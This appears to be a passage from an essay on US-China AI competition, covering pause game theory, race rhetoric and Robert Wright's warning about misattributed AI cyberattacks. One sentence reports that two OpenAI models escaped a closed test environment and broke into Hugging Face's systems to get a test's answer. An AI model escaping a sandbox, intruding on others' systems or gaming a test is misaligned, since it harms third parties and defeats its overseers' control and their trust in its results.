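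### Does the size of the lead matter?

The case for restraint also depends on how far ahead the United States is, and computing power is one way to measure this. Suppose China's largest AI data centre had one sixteenth of the computing capacity of America's largest.

If capacity at the largest sites doubled every six months, the Chinese site would be two years behind. This would be only a rough guide to the gap between the countries, because it leaves out their other data centres and any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A follower can also learn from the leader's discoveries, so a two-year gap in computing power may lead to a smaller gap in what the models can do.

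Even so, a lead of that size would be hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States can't spare a few weeks. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state with a 95 per cent chance of winning pauses regardless of what its rival does, because it gives up little by being careful. American leaders, however, have treated the lead as a reason to keep going.

Opponents of a pause have one good argument. A country can use up its lead only once, so a two-year lead over China could not support a pause much longer than two years unless China slowed down as well. That would limit how long a pause could last, but it is not a reason to reject every pause. As with the missile gap, better information might change estimates of the lead without changing policy.

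### Does talk of a race help create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is under way. Such talk can make safety work seem optional and make it harder for rivals to discuss common problems. It can also start a real race by persuading each side that the other is racing. They suggested that researchers and governments present AI as a shared effort for the common good.

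Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), after American politicians and companies began talking about a race with China to build superintelligence. He argued that little evidence showed that China's leaders were pursuing this goal, and that Americans could bring about the competition they feared by acting as if China were pursuing it.

The stag hunt shows how this could happen. Suppose each government will hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same, and both start with an estimate of 60%. Then an American president says that whoever wins with AI wins, and Chinese officials lower their estimate to 40%. China speeds up, and American officials notice and lower their estimate too. Both countries end up racing, though neither wanted to and both read the evidence correctly at each step.

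Politicians and companies can also use competition with China as an argument in domestic politics. Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown, and companies can cite it when they oppose regulation. The public seems less persuaded, since far fewer people in the AP-NORC survey gave high importance to competing with China than to keeping AI under human control. The share of Americans with a favourable view of China also rose from 14 per cent in 2023 to 27 per cent, according to NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*.

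People who think the competition is real can reply that talk of a race did not create it. China announced its aim of leading the world in AI a year before Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh published their first paper. AI has military and commercial value whatever people call the contest, and American companies would compete with one another for customers even if China did not exist. In a prisoner's dilemma, using different words would not change either side's best choice, and a government that stopped talking about a race while its rival kept competing would lose.

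Both sides could be right about different things. Competition for markets and military advantage exists, but the claim that there is a race to superintelligence that justifies cutting safety is more specific and needs its own evidence. Vocabulary also matters less than the policies that accompany it. Chinese officials could dismiss the United States' renaming of the technology to "super intelligence" as showmanship, but they would have to take seriously a rule that cut off their companies' supply of chips.

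To test the argument, a researcher would need cases in which leaders changed how they spoke about a rival before either side changed its spending. Otherwise, rhetoric and spending may change together because the same dispute causes both, as may happen with arms races and war.

### Wright's "rational actorism"

In July 2026 the writer Robert Wright, who publishes the newsletter NonZero, accused America's foreign policy elites of "rational actorism", his term for a naive faith in human rationality. He was responding to two events. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models, during a test of their cyberattack abilities, had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to find the answer to the test. Hugging Face had discovered the break-in without knowing who was responsible. In the same week, an American official had said Trump was in "revenge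 mode" as he bombed Iran.

Wright imagined criminals or terrorists using an AI agent to shut down part of the American power grid. In his scenario, politicians hostile to China blame Beijing on thin evidence, a rash president attacks Chinese power stations, and China retaliates. He did not think this likely within a year or two, but thought that even a small chance of war between nuclear powers deserved far more attention.

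Wright had first described the scenario in a social media post. Shashank Joshi, the Economist's Washington bureau chief, replied that the United States was unlikely to blame China wrongly for such an attack, and that retaliation for cyberattacks had usually been limited and had not led to a spiral. A well-known figure in AI policy, whom Wright did not name, replied privately that "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion". Wright built his theory from these replies, so neither responds to the theory itself. He countered that both assumed a president who appoints capable intelligence officials and listens to them.

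Two replies are very little evidence about a whole profession, as Wright jokingly conceded. Joshi's reply was also partly a claim about how governments have behaved in the past, which does not assume that they are rational. But past cyberattacks came mostly from people, and earlier presidents' restraint is a poor guide to how a president will act when his advisers may not challenge him.

Wright could be right to worry even if Joshi is right about almost every incident. Suppose that after a serious attack by an AI agent there is a 10 per cent chance that the United States wrongly blames China, a 50 per cent chance that it then retaliates, and a 10 per cent chance that the exchange gets out of control. The risk is 0.5 per cent from one attack and nearly 10 per cent over 20 attacks. Even if leaders were no wiser, an incident channel that lowered the chance of wrongful blame to 2 per cent would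 reduce the risk over 20 attacks to about 2 per cent.

Wright thought that people in San Francisco's AI industry were too fond of game theory and had too simple a view of how people behave. He thought foreign policy experts, by contrast, notice the domestic pressures on their own politicians but underestimate those on an adversary. For example, Xi may sometimes have to indulge popular nationalism, though Americans may think his power leaves him free to pursue China's interests calmly.

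The survey experiments described earlier give this some support, since Chinese respondents judged concessions more harshly after American military threats. They do not show how much Xi worries about such opinions, and he has far more control over public debate than an American president. But if public opinion constrains him at all, a model in which he can accept any deal that benefits China will predict agreements he could not defend at home. Each leader could then publicly demand a concession that the other cannot make, and take the refusal as proof that the other prefers to race.
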